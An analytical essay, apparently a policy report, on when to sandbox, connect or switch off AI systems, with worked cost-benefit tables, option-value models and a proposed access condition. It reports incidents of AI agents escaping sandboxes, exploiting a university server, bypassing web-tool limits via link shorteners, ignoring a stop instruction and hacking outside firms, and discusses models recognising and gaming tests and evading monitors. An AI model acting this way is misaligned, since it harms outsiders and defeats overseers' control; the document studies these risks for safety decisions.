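The low-bandwidth oracle picks from a short list of answers that its operators have judged safe. People read its choice, so it can still make a prediction come true, for instance by naming a share that investors then rush to buy. It works best on questions whose right answer doesn't depend on whether anyone hears it. To choose among research projects, the operators could fund the oracle's pick and another project at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its pick did. But someone has to write the list, so the oracle can't propose a project that nobody has thought of.

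Safety also depends on the oracle optimizing only for the current question. Suppose operators believe that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. But if they can't verify and reward the first half before asking for the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

Both designs rule out much of what makes an AI system useful in conversation. *Contest*, a call for good questions to put to such oracles, acknowledges that users can't ask whatever they like or hold long discussions to clarify terms. A later online analysis, *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, argues that counterfactual oracles can be much safer than ordinary ones, but that this depends on which imagined world the model uses and how it represents that world internally. It adds that the versions people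 know how to build are less safe than some they don't know how to build. This is a serious limitation, because the proof of safety assumes an oracle that pursues only its reward for the current question, and nobody can yet confirm that a trained model does this. The designs also do nothing about misuse, because an honest answer can still help a criminal.

### Whether to open another channel

Researchers learn about a sandboxed system through channels such as its written answers, test scores and tools that display its internal workings. Each channel also gives the system another way to influence those researchers, who may be able to let it out. A 2022 analysis on an online forum for AI safety research argued that the expected harm from opening one more channel can exceed its scientific value. The analysis cited Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe that the company's LaMDA chatbot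 was sentient, shared confidential information about it and lost his job.

According to the analysis, whether a channel is worth opening depends on how much it reveals per bit, how capable the system is and how secure the box is. Researchers should begin with the tests that reveal the most per bit and skip any whose risk per bit exceeds its benefit. An automatic test that reports a percentage is better than a team reading every transcript. For a sufficiently capable system, researchers should remove tools and people by default, according to the same analysis.

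A channel is worth opening if its scientific benefit exceeds the increase it causes in p, multiplied by D. If the science is worth $100,000 and a breach would cost $50 million, the channel may raise p by up to 0.2 percentage points. If a breach would cost $4 billion, the limit is 0.0025 points, which is far too small to measure. The basic argument is therefore sound, and the case for asking for a score instead of a transcript grows stronger as the possible damage increases.

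Counting risk per bit is harder to defend. By the table above, 200 pages of transcripts carry about 90,000 times as many bits as a percentage, but they are unlikely to be 90,000 times as dangerous. In the persuasion experiment, cutting the claims by two-thirds removed less than a third of the effect, which suggests that the first few claims account for much of it. If so, shortening a long report slightly adds little safety, and the large gain comes from replacing prose with a number. The paper concedes that bits may not be the best measure, partly because people judge better when they have time to think.

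The analysis also omits the breaches that a channel can prevent. If a tool for viewing the system's internal activity cuts the software firm's p from 0.02 to 0.01, it saves $500,000 a year at a D of $50 million, five times the $100,000 the science is worth. Removing the tool would protect the staff from one route of influence but make them less likely to notice the others. In the 2026 breaches, as far as the published accounts show, the agents got out through network connections, and none had to persuade its operator's staff to release it. This could change as systems improve, but for now it favours keeping the channels that help staff detect a breach.

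An operator can also make a channel safer by separating the people who read it from those who can open the sandbox. Suppose ten people read the system's answers, each has a 1 per cent chance of being persuaded to connect it to the internet, and any one of them can do so. The chance that at least one is persuaded is about 9.6 per cent. If two of them have to agree, the chance of a connection falls to about 0.4 per cent. The lower figure holds only if the readers judge independently, and an argument that convinces one of them may well convince the next. It is safer if one of the two people who must agree hasn't read the answers.

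## Combining the terms into a decision

An operator can compare the three options by subtracting each one's costs and expected harms from its yearly value. The total for not running the system is zero. The other two totals are below, with 1 marking the figures for the sandboxed system and 2 those for the connected one.

Sandboxed: rV − M₁ − p₁D₁ − H₁

Connected: V − M₂ − p₂D₂ − H₂

### Two tests

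Subtracting one total from the other gives the first test. The sandbox beats connection when

(1 − r)V < (p₂D₂ − p₁D₁) + (M₂ − M₁) + (H₂ − H₁).

The left side is the value the operator gives up by sandboxing the system. The right side is what it saves in breach damage, monitoring and answer harm. If people get the same answers and use them in the same way, H₁ equals H₂ and the last bracket is zero. But the answers and their use often differ. A sandboxed system working from old data may make more mistakes, while a connected one may act on its mistakes before anyone has read them.

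The second test is whether to run the system at all. The sandbox beats not running when

rV > M₁ + p₁D₁ + H₁.

H always counts in the second test, because a system that is switched off gives no answers. The ordinary bill for computing power also counts, although it cancels out of the first test because it is about the same whether the system is sandboxed or connected. If the sandbox fails both tests, connecting the system could still be worthwhile, so the operator has to check whether the connected total is above zero.

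### A worked case

The figures in this example are invented and in millions of dollars a year. V is 100, r is 0.9, and a breach would cost 1,000 either way.

| | Sandboxed | Connected |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 90 | 100 |
| Monitoring cost | 12 | 20 |
| Expected breach damage | 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 |
| Answer harm | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 69 | 52 |

Sandboxing loses 10 in value but saves 19 in breach damage and 8 in monitoring, for a net gain of 17. It remains the better choice until r falls to 0.73, where the lost value equals the 27 saved. It also easily passes the second test, with 69 left over to pay for computing.

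Suppose instead that people value the system mainly for what it does, so r is 0.4, and everything else stays the same. Sandboxing then loses $60 million and saves only $27 million, so connecting the system is better. Sandboxing still saves $8 million on monitoring, so to break even it would have to reduce expected breach damage by $52 million. That reduction is 0.019 × D, so connection remains the better choice unless a breach would cost more than about $2.74 billion.

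As D rises, the best choice is first to connect the system, then to sandbox it, and finally to switch it off. For the system with r at 0.9, connecting is best if a breach would cost less than $105 million, and sandboxing is best from there up to $70 billion. For the system with r at 0.4, sandboxing is best only if a breach would cost between about $2.7 billion and $20 billion.

The software firm from the earlier sections is a closer call. Its V is $10 million and r is 0.47, so sandboxing loses $5.26 million. Sandboxing also lowers p from 0.10 to 0.02, which saves $4 million in expected breach damage because D is $50 million. It saves another $0.4 million in monitoring, so connecting the system is better by $0.86 million.

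Either of two changes would reverse that result. If the system writes repair scripts and staff run them, the sandbox keeps another $1 million of value and comes out ahead by $0.14 million. In the sandbox, engineers catch 90 per cent of the 88 bad repairs that the system recommends each year. If the connected system installed its own repairs and the firm's checks caught only 10 per cent of the bad ones, the harm from error, H, would rise from $176,000 to about $1.58 million, and the sandbox would come out ahead by about $0.55 million.

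### Which numbers matter most

The next table again uses the system with r at 0.9, where the sandbox leads by 17. For each input, it shows the break-even value, at which the two options are equal with the other inputs held fixed.

| Input | Value used | Lead if halved | Lead if doubled | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 100 | 22 | 7 | 270 |
| Share of value lost, 1 − r | 0.1 | 22 | 7 | 0.27 |
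| D | 1,000 | 7.5 | 36 | 105 |
| p, connected | 0.02 | 7 | 37 | 0.003 |
| p, sandboxed | 0.001 | 17.5 | 16 | 0.018 |
| M, connected | 20 | 7 | 37 | 3 |
| M, sandboxed | 12 | 23 | 5 | 29 |

Halving or doubling any one input doesn't change which option wins. The connected system's monitoring cost affects the result as much as its breach probability does, but an operator can estimate wages and computing bills fairly well. The operator's guesses for p and D could easily be ten times too high, given how widely the breach rates published in 2026 vary. If the connected system's p were 0.002, the connected system would win by 1, and if D were 100, the two options would be almost tied.

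The sandbox's breach probability hardly affects this choice. Even if it were ten times higher, the sandbox would still lead by 8. An operator choosing between the two will therefore learn more by studying what the connected system does with its access than by trying to show that the sandbox almost never fails.

This changes when the damage could be enormous and the question is whether to run the system at all. At a D of 50,000, the sandboxed system is worth 20 a year. Doubling its p from 0.001 to 0.002 adds 50 to the expected damage, so the operator would do better to switch the system off.

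### One degree of access at a time

The operator can repeat the first test for each step from one degree of access to the next. The table extends the worked case to all five degrees. D is 1,000 for the first four and 1,600 for physical equipment. The totals leave out H, which is the same for every degree.

| Degree of access | Value | Monitoring cost | Expected breach damage | Total | Change from the row above |
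|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | 80 | 11 | 0.5 | 68.5 | – |
| Offline copy of the web | 90 | 12 | 1 | 77 | +8.5 |
| Filtered network | 96 | 14 | 4 | 78 | +1 |
| Live internet | 100 | 20 | 20 | 60 | −18 |
| Physical equipment | 110 | 25 | 40 | 45 | −15 |

An operator that compared only the air gap with live internet would choose the air gap and miss the 9.5 that a filtered network adds. Most of that gain comes from the offline copy, and the filtered network adds only 1 more. If the filtered network's p were 0.006 instead of 0.004, the offline copy would be the better choice. That p can easily rise that much as staff add services to the approved list, so the operator should repeat this comparison whenever the list grows.

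Even if one step toward wider access fails, a later one may still be worth taking, because an operator can combine different kinds of access. A chemistry laboratory might keep its system air-gapped but let it control a small robot. If that brought the value to 94, the monitoring cost to 13 and the expected damage to 1.5, the total would be 79.5, higher than the total in any row of the table.

### When a breach could kill people

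To include deaths in D, the operator has to assign them a dollar value. Governments do this with the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. American agencies use about that figure, or more, when they write safety rules.

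In the earlier example, the software firm let its system run a production line, where one breach in 50 did $200 million of damage to the machines. If each of those breaches also killed five people, the deaths would add $50 million per breach, or $1 million averaged over all breaches, raising D from $54 million to $55 million. In the worked case, a breach with no other costs would reach the break-even value of $105 million if it killed about ten people on average. For the system valued for acting, the number is about 274.

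Many people would object to an operator risking ten deaths because the calculation came out slightly in favour. To address this, the operator can first set a limit on the risk to any one person, and then apply the tests only to options within that limit.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the $10 million figure to a disaster that kills everyone. At that value, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). But the money is well spent only if it reduces the risk, so Jones's model includes how effective the spending is.

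In the model's main case, AI poses a one-time 1 per cent risk of killing everyone, ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. A typical 40-year-old expects to have 30 years left when the danger arrives, and Jones values those years at about 120 times a year's consumption. Multiplying 120 by 1 per cent and then by a half gives 0.6, so people would give up 60 per cent of one year's GDP to eliminate the removable risk.

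Jones then derives a break-even condition: spending something is worthwhile if the product of the effectiveness of a year's GDP (0.5), the number of years (10) and the 0.6 is more than 1. The product here is 3, so the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety. Later dollars buy less, and people miss them more as they get poorer. Taking both into account, Jones finds that the best amount is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. Counting one, equal in size to the present population, raises the best amount to 29.5 per cent.

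Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026).

These results depend on the ranges Jones chose. Jones varied the risk evenly between 0 and 2 per cent, and nobody has data on how much spending a year's GDP would reduce it. Jones also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent from Covid-19, but admits there is little reason to think that was the right amount. The break-even condition is more useful to an operator. If the spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would fall from 3 to 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero.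 A large possible disaster therefore doesn't justify a precaution that barely reduces its probability.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending against catastrophes, without any special concern for the distant future.

The same valuation can dominate an operator's estimate of D. About 340 million people live in the United States, so at $10 million each their lives total $3.4 quadrillion. If one breach in a million led to all their deaths, D would rise by $3.4 billion, which would be enough to justify sandboxing even the system with r at 0.4. If roughly one breach in 50,000 did, the system with r at 0.9 would no longer be worth running even in its sandbox. Nobody can measure probabilities this small. The $10 million figure is also based on small risks to individuals, and it is unclear whether multiplying it by a whole population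 gives the right answer.

In earlier work, Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. *The AI Dilemma*, an online extension of that work, finds less reason to accept a high risk if the economy can also grow without deploying the AI. Likewise, an operator that gets most of a system's value while it is sandboxed has less reason to accept the risk of connecting it.

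### What must be true

An operator can also start from the precaution and work out what would make it worth its cost. RAND, an American policy research organisation, took this approach in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, an October 2025 report by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger. The report explores what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs, according to RAND's web page *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks*, which lists it as related research.

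*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) adds that the 2025 report modeled plausible AI incidents on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. The costs of these AI incidents ranged from millions of dollars to billions or more, though even the largest fell well short of a national catastrophe.

RAND's question is easy to apply to the worked case. With r at 0.9, the sandbox loses $10 million in value and saves $8 million in monitoring, so it pays if it prevents more than $2 million of expected breach damage a year. With r at 0.4, it has to prevent more than $52 million. The table shows how far the sandbox must lower the yearly probability of a breach to pay for itself, for damages across roughly the range that Jackson describes.

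| Damage from a breach | Fall in p needed if r is 0.9 | Fall in p needed if r is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20 percentage points | Impossible |
| $100 million | 2 points | 52 points |
| $1 billion | 0.2 points | 5.2 points |
| $10 billion | 0.02 points | 0.52 points |

The sandbox in the worked case lowers p by 1.9 points. The operator can use the table without knowing exactly what a breach would cost. If r is 0.9 and a breach would probably cost at least several hundred million dollars, the sandbox is worth having.

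Jackson argues that firms and countries should aim for the largest benefit after subtracting losses from accidents, and that they can increase this net benefit by getting better at recovery. On the first test, better recovery helps the connected system more than the sandboxed one. If better backups halved D in the worked case, the connected system would gain 10 a year and the sandboxed one only 0.5, so the sandbox's lead would shrink from 17 to 7.5. An operator with good backups therefore has a stronger case for connecting its system, if those backups would work against the kind of breach it expects.

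*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), another RAND report, applies break-even analysis to a whole economy. It compares two futures, one in which AI assists people and one in which it acts autonomously, and estimates the growth lost by giving up autonomous AI until 2045. To make up for that loss, benefits outside the model, such as safety, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times today's annual GDP.

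If avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000, or about 1.2 years of GDP per person, as in Jones's figures, then giving up autonomous AI would have to lower everyone's risk of death by roughly 1 to 2.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who puts the danger from AI at 10 per cent might find that plausible, but it exceeds the entire risk for someone who puts the danger at 0.1 per cent. The comparison is rough, since it combines two models with different assumptions. It also treats the choice as all or nothing, whereas an operator can sandbox some uses and connect others.

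### The objection that the numbers are invented

A sceptic could say that these calculations only make guesses look scientific. Nobody has measured p for a particular sandbox, and D may depend on a disaster that has never happened, yet the worked case gives the sandbox a $17 million advantage. Someone who already wants to connect the system can also pick inputs that favour connecting it.

A decision needs much less precision than the total suggests. In the worked case, the operator only has to judge whether a breach would cost more or less than $105 million, or whether the connected system's yearly chance of one is above or below 0.3 per cent. People who disagree widely about the exact figures may still agree on whether they are above or below these break-even values. Publishing the values also makes it harder to pick convenient inputs, because critics can see which estimate the decision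 depends on.

This reply is convincing when only one input is in serious doubt. But each break-even value assumes that all the other inputs are right, and several moderate errors can add up. Doubling V while halving both D and the connected system's p moves the sandbox from 17 ahead to 7.5 behind, although none of those changes would reverse the result alone. The operator should therefore also test a few combinations in which every input is less favorable to its preferred option.

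Sometimes the break-even value falls in the middle of the plausible range. The software firm should connect its system if the connected p is below about 11.7 per cent and otherwise sandbox it. Its estimate of 10 per cent is the product of two guesses and could easily be off by a factor of four. The firm should improve those guesses with tests and response drills, because more arithmetic won't settle the matter.

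## When to open the sandbox

An operator that keeps a system sandboxed this year can still connect it next year, when the operator will know more from its own tests and from other companies' incidents. If it connects the system now and a breach follows, it can't undo the breach. Comparing yearly totals as if the choice were final leaves out these differences, and so makes connecting look better than it is.

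Option value is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists first worked this out for land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how much people will come to value it. The owner can leave it wild this year and still build next year, but can't restore it after building. Arrow and Fisher showed that losing this choice counts as a cost of building, even for an owner who doesn't mind risk. In the same year, Claude Henry showed in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages take the irreversible step too often.

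OpenAI uses a related idea to decide which dangers to prepare for. One of the five criteria in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable".

### A two-period case

Suppose a system will be useful for two periods. If it is safe, which has a probability of 0.95, it earns 100 in each period it is connected. If it is unsafe, connecting it in either period leads to a total loss of 3,000. In the sandbox it earns 60 a period whether it is safe or not. (These figures are invented, and in millions of dollars.)

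| Plan | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Connect at once | 0.95 × 200 − 0.05 × 3,000 | 40 |
| Stay sandboxed | 60 + 60 | 120 |
| Sandbox first, run a perfect test, connect if safe | 60 + 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 60 | 158 |

If the operator had to fix its plan for both periods now, the most it could get would be 120. Being able to decide after the test adds 38, which is the option value.

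In this example, a one-off comparison between connecting at once and staying sandboxed correctly rules out connecting at once, but such a comparison can mislead because it omits the option of testing first. If the chance that the system is unsafe were 2 per cent instead of 5, connecting at once would be worth 136, more than staying sandboxed, but testing first would be worth about 159. Connecting at once is the best plan only if that chance is below about 1.3 per cent, although it beats staying sandboxed up to 2.5 per cent.

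No real test is perfect, so suppose the test passes a share q of unsafe systems. An unsafe system that passes loses 3,000 instead of earning 60, so the average result falls by 0.05 × 3,060 × q, to 158 − 153q. Opening the sandbox after a pass is therefore better than keeping the system sandboxed only when q is below about 0.25. When q is 0.25, a system that passes has about a 1.3 per cent chance of being unsafe, compared with 5 per cent before the test.

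A test can also fail safe systems. Each such failure lowers the result by 40, because a safe system stays in the sandbox unnecessarily. If the test fails a share f of safe systems, the average result falls by another 38f. A strict test that passes 2 per cent of unsafe systems and fails 30 per cent of safe ones is worth about 144, while a lenient test that passes 15 per cent of unsafe systems and fails 5 per cent of safe ones is worth about 133. The operator should therefore accept a good many false alarms.

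Testing shouldn't go on forever, though, because each extra period in the sandbox means an average loss of 38. If the first test misses fewer than about a quarter of unsafe systems, even a perfect second test isn't worth another whole period. A quick test that takes a tenth of a period means a loss of only about 4, so it is worth running if it lowers q by about 0.025.

OpenAI faced a similar choice in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Waiting has option value only if the smaller runs show how the large one will behave. Tests on the smaller runs would miss a behaviour that appears only in more capable models.

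### What a sandboxed test can miss

A system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of the unsafe systems that don't recognise it and none of those that do. If 20 per cent of unsafe systems recognise it, q is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.28, and a pass no longer justifies opening the sandbox. Improving the test for the other 80 per cent would help only a little, since q can't fall below 0.2.

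A system that recognises a test can also look worse than it is, as may have happened when Anthropic's newer models recognised the company's reconstruction of an incident as a simulation. Testers therefore need to know whether the system recognised the test before interpreting the result. OpenAI's September guidelines, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend tracking this and setting thresholds that block further progress. They also recommend hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that score it in training. Otherwise the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well, and monitors would lose a good source of evidence.

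OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on "metagaming" in evaluations and in training. A model is metagaming when it reasons about how someone will judge it instead of about the task. OpenAI also tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating the model's deployment on the company's internal coding work. Real tasks from employees probably contain fewer clues that the model is being tested.

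An offline copy of the web leaves out much of what can go wrong on the real one. According to The Tribune, Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a scientific tool hosted on the university's server, then broke into the server by using a flaw in a script to run commands. Stored web pages normally don't include scripts that run on the site's own computers, so a test on stored pages would probably have missed this. Other Claude models used link-shortening services to get round limits on their web tools, which was possible only because those services were live.

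The copy is better for testing whether a system follows instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a real form after being told to stop before submitting it. A simulated form would have revealed the same mistake without troubling anyone. Testers can also plant software flaws in the copy, but only the kinds they have thought of. OpenAI's guidelines recommend red-teaming the internet cache, which tests whether a model can escape through the copy but reveals little about how well the copy resembles the web.

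### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Two economic models reach opposite conclusions about how fast to adopt a risky technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider a technology that raises productivity in many industries but may cause a disaster, after which some industries might be unable to stop using it. Society learns about the danger over time, so adoption should start slowly and speed up as years pass without a disaster. If the damage would be large and would grow with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly.

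Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), assumes instead that regulators learn about harms from real-world use. They then learn little by waiting, and faster adoption reveals problems sooner. The case for speed is stronger if society can reverse the adoption.

The disagreement is about whether people can learn without using the technology. In the two-period case, a perfect sandbox test makes waiting worthwhile. If only connected use could show whether the system was safe, the operator would learn nothing from the first period in the sandbox, and the option value would disappear.

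That alone doesn't justify connecting, because the operator would still choose 120 over 40. Mistakes must also do little damage. Suppose an unsafe system would do only 100 of damage before the operator noticed and returned it to the sandbox. Connecting at once would then be worth 0.95 × 200 + 0.05 × (60 − 100), or 188, more than a perfect sandbox test could provide. Learning by use is better than the perfect test as long as the damage is below 700.

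The events of 2026 support both assumptions to some extent. OpenAI's red-teaming agents found escapes from virtual machines and hidden ways to communicate, without anyone having to connect a model to the internet. But the companies learned about the link shorteners and the university server from live use, and learning that way can harm outsiders. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

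A limited trial combines the two ways of learning. Suppose the operator gives the system access to a few live sites for one period. A safe system earns 70 and an unsafe one loses 300, and either way the operator learns which it has. The plan is worth 149.5 on average, so it beats any sandbox test that passes more than about 6 per cent of unsafe systems. This result depends on the loss being limited to 300. If an unsafe system could use those few sites to reach others, the trial would carry much of the risk of a full connection while earning less.

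*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI widens access in stages. Its models train offline, but once a model is deployed internally, employees can give it broader internet access and let it use the messaging service Slack and the company's code. OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This limits the damage only if somebody gives the order in time, and in September nobody gave it for more than two hours.

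### When the average loss is unknown

The two-period case assumes that everyone knows an unsafe system would cause a loss of 3,000. If the worst losses are extreme and nobody knows how likely they are, the average loss becomes unreliable.

Suppose every breach costs at least $1 million, and the chance that it costs more than $x million is 1/x^α. Huge losses are more common when α is smaller. When α is above 1, the average loss is α/(α − 1) million dollars, which is $3 million if α is 1.5 and $11 million if α is 1.1. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. An operator who estimated α at 1.1 from 30 past breaches would have a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the average loss could be $3 million or infinite.

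Real losses have an upper limit because there is only so much to lose, so the average loss is finite. But it depends heavily on that limit. If α is 0.7, the average is about $208 million with a limit of $1 trillion and about $835 million with a limit of $100 trillion. We can't determine from past breaches how bad the worst possible breach could be.

In a similar argument about climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that when people are very unsure about extreme outcomes, those outcomes can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. Taken literally, this would rule out running even a sandboxed system, since no sandbox has a zero chance of failure. But switching a system off could also cause an extreme loss, for instance if it would have found a treatment during a pandemic. When the possible losses on both sides are infinite or unknown, we can't use expected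 value to choose between running the system and switching it off.

We can still calculate how good a test would have to be for different losses. In the two-period case, the highest acceptable q is 760/(L + 60), where L is the loss from connecting an unsafe system. The last column, based on the rule of three, gives the number of unsafe systems the test would have to catch, without missing any, to show with 95 per cent confidence that q is no higher than this limit.

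| Loss (L) | Highest acceptable q | Unsafe systems to catch without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.25 | 12 |
| 30,000 | 0.025 | 120 |
| 300,000 | 0.0025 | 1,200 |

If an operator thinks losses of 3,000 and 300,000 are equally likely, the average is 151,500, and the test has to catch about 600. Both results depend almost entirely on the larger loss, which may be little more than a guess.

Testers can deliberately train models to misbehave and see whether the test catches them. They could produce 12 varied models, but 1,200 would mostly be copies of one another and would count as far fewer. So when the potential loss is largest, no realistic test can justify full access. The operator can keep the sandbox closed or reduce the potential loss by opening only channels through which an unsafe system could do limited damage.

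### What the companies say they are waiting for

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their restrictions of October 2026 as temporary. Anthropic will restore live access in its internal evaluations once it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. OpenAI will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Campbell notes that it didn't say what those improvements would be.

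Anthropic's condition is easier to check because it concerns particular behaviours, such as getting round restrictions on real websites, and evaluators can measure how often monitors catch them. However, Anthropic doesn't give a figure for what counts as "reliable".

OpenAI's condition is broader because whether safeguards justify access depends on the benefits as well as the risks. That is a sensible way to decide, but without figures an outsider can't tell when OpenAI has met the condition. The company also bases its decision on the state of alignment research, its monitoring systems and the security of internet infrastructure. It has little control over the last of these, so it could have excellent monitors and still have to wait for other organisations to repair their websites.

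Monitoring can make up for an imperfect test. If live monitors stop a share b of the unsafe systems that pass the test, early enough to prevent any damage, and the operator returns those systems to the sandbox, the average result in the two-period case becomes 158 − 153q(1 − b). If the test misses half of unsafe systems and the monitors miss half of those, a quarter go undetected, which is almost exactly the break-even point. If each misses 30 per cent, 9 per cent go undetected, and opening is worth about 144. This assumes that the test and the monitors miss systems independently, but a system that can recognise a test may also be good at avoiding monitors.

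Like Anthropic, OpenAI has tested its monitors on an incident it already knew about, which is only weak evidence of how well they would detect a new one. It ran its records of the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today. That was more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face, so staff would have had time to stop them.

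The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) set itself a more concrete condition. After its agents acted against real people in July, it paused its riskiest cyber tests and said it first had to tighten control of internet access, monitor in real time, and rethink how it designs the tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had made all three changes by October 1 and could resume most of its testing. Anyone with access to AISI's systems could check whether it had made these changes, but that would not show whether they work, because AISI could meet the condition with a monitor that catches very little.

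On November 18, OpenAI restated its rule that frontier models would train without live internet access. Two days earlier, it had signed agreements with four outside assessors, who could eventually supply better evidence. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are more useful than a general promise of adequate safeguards because each could turn out to be false. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the assessors don't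 get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

OpenAI's leaders have since moved closer to Anthropic's emphasis on monitoring. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), published on December 1, reports their proposal that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each set level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. The proposal covers how capable models may become, but not when OpenAI would reconnect them. It would define the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's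 published figures.

### A condition that someone could check

Suppose the software firm wants its system to look up newly disclosed flaws on the live web. The firm could publish a condition like this before testing begins, so that nobody can lower the standard after seeing the results.

| Part of the condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Access to open | Reading live pages, without logging in or submitting forms |
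| Behaviour to rule out | Exploiting a flaw in a website, getting round a restriction or sending information out |
| Detection | Monitors stop all of 60 planted cases that their builders have not seen |
| Recognition of tests | The system shows signs of recognising the test in fewer than 5 per cent of runs |
| Shutdown | Staff cut the connection within five minutes in each of ten unannounced drills |
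| Judge | An outside tester, who chooses the cases and publishes the results |
| Closing again | A new model, a new tool or a missed case ends the access until the firm repeats the tests |

The firm should base the detection rate it requires on its own break-even chance of a breach. It put the chance that a connected system would misuse its access at 25 per cent a year, and connecting is worthwhile only if the chance of a breach is below about 11.7 per cent, so monitors and staff must stop at least 53 per cent of misuse before it does damage. If a breach would cost $500 million instead of $50 million, they must stop about 88 per cent. If they stop all 60 of 60 planted cases, the rule of three implies that the true rate is probably above 95 per cent. That is enough in both scenarios, provided that the planted cases resemble what the system would do.

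The limit on how often the system recognises tests is weaker than it looks, because testers can count only the cases where it shows signs of it, and it may recognise a test without writing anything down. Mixing test cases into ordinary work would help, since the system would have fewer clues that it was being tested.

The drills check whether people can act on an alert. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, recommends practising emergency shutdowns and using short-lived credentials that staff can revoke. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The guidance covers test environments, but the same precautions make sense for a system that an operator has just connected.

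An outside judge is useful because operators miss flaws in their own systems. According to NDTV, in October METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, even though OpenAI had been using its own agents to search its research environment for weaknesses.

The firm also has to be able to close the sandbox again. If its engineers come to depend on live access, they may be reluctant to give it up after one missed case. Keeping the offline copy of the web up to date would let the engineers keep working while the firm repeats the tests, and would cost $50,000 a year according to the earlier budget.

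## Who pays, who benefits and the pressure to connect

The totals in the worked case include every cost, no matter who bears it. A firm usually counts only the costs it expects to bear, but much of the damage from a breach falls on other people. OpenAI's escaped models hacked several outside companies and compromised data belonging to a customer of another, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

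### A firm that pays a tenth of the damage

In the worked case with r at 0.9, the sandbox was better by $17 million a year, since it gave up $10 million of value but saved $8 million in monitoring and $19 million in expected breach damage. Suppose the firm would pay only a tenth of the damage from a breach. Its share of the expected damage is then $1.9 million, so the sandbox saves the firm $9.9 million but costs it $10 million in lost value. The firm gains $0.1 million a year by connecting the system, while society as a whole loses $17 million. The firm would choose the sandbox only if it expected to pay more than about 10.5 per cent of the damage.

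Such a firm also has less reason to watch the system once it is connected. Suppose cutting monitoring from $20 million to $10 million a year would double the yearly chance of a breach, from 2 to 4 per cent. The cut would add $20 million a year in expected damage, which would deter a firm that paid for all of it. A firm that pays only a tenth would make the cut, because it would save $10 million and bear $2 million of the added damage. Its gain from connecting would rise from $0.1 million to $8.1 million a year, and society's loss would rise from $17 million to $27 million.

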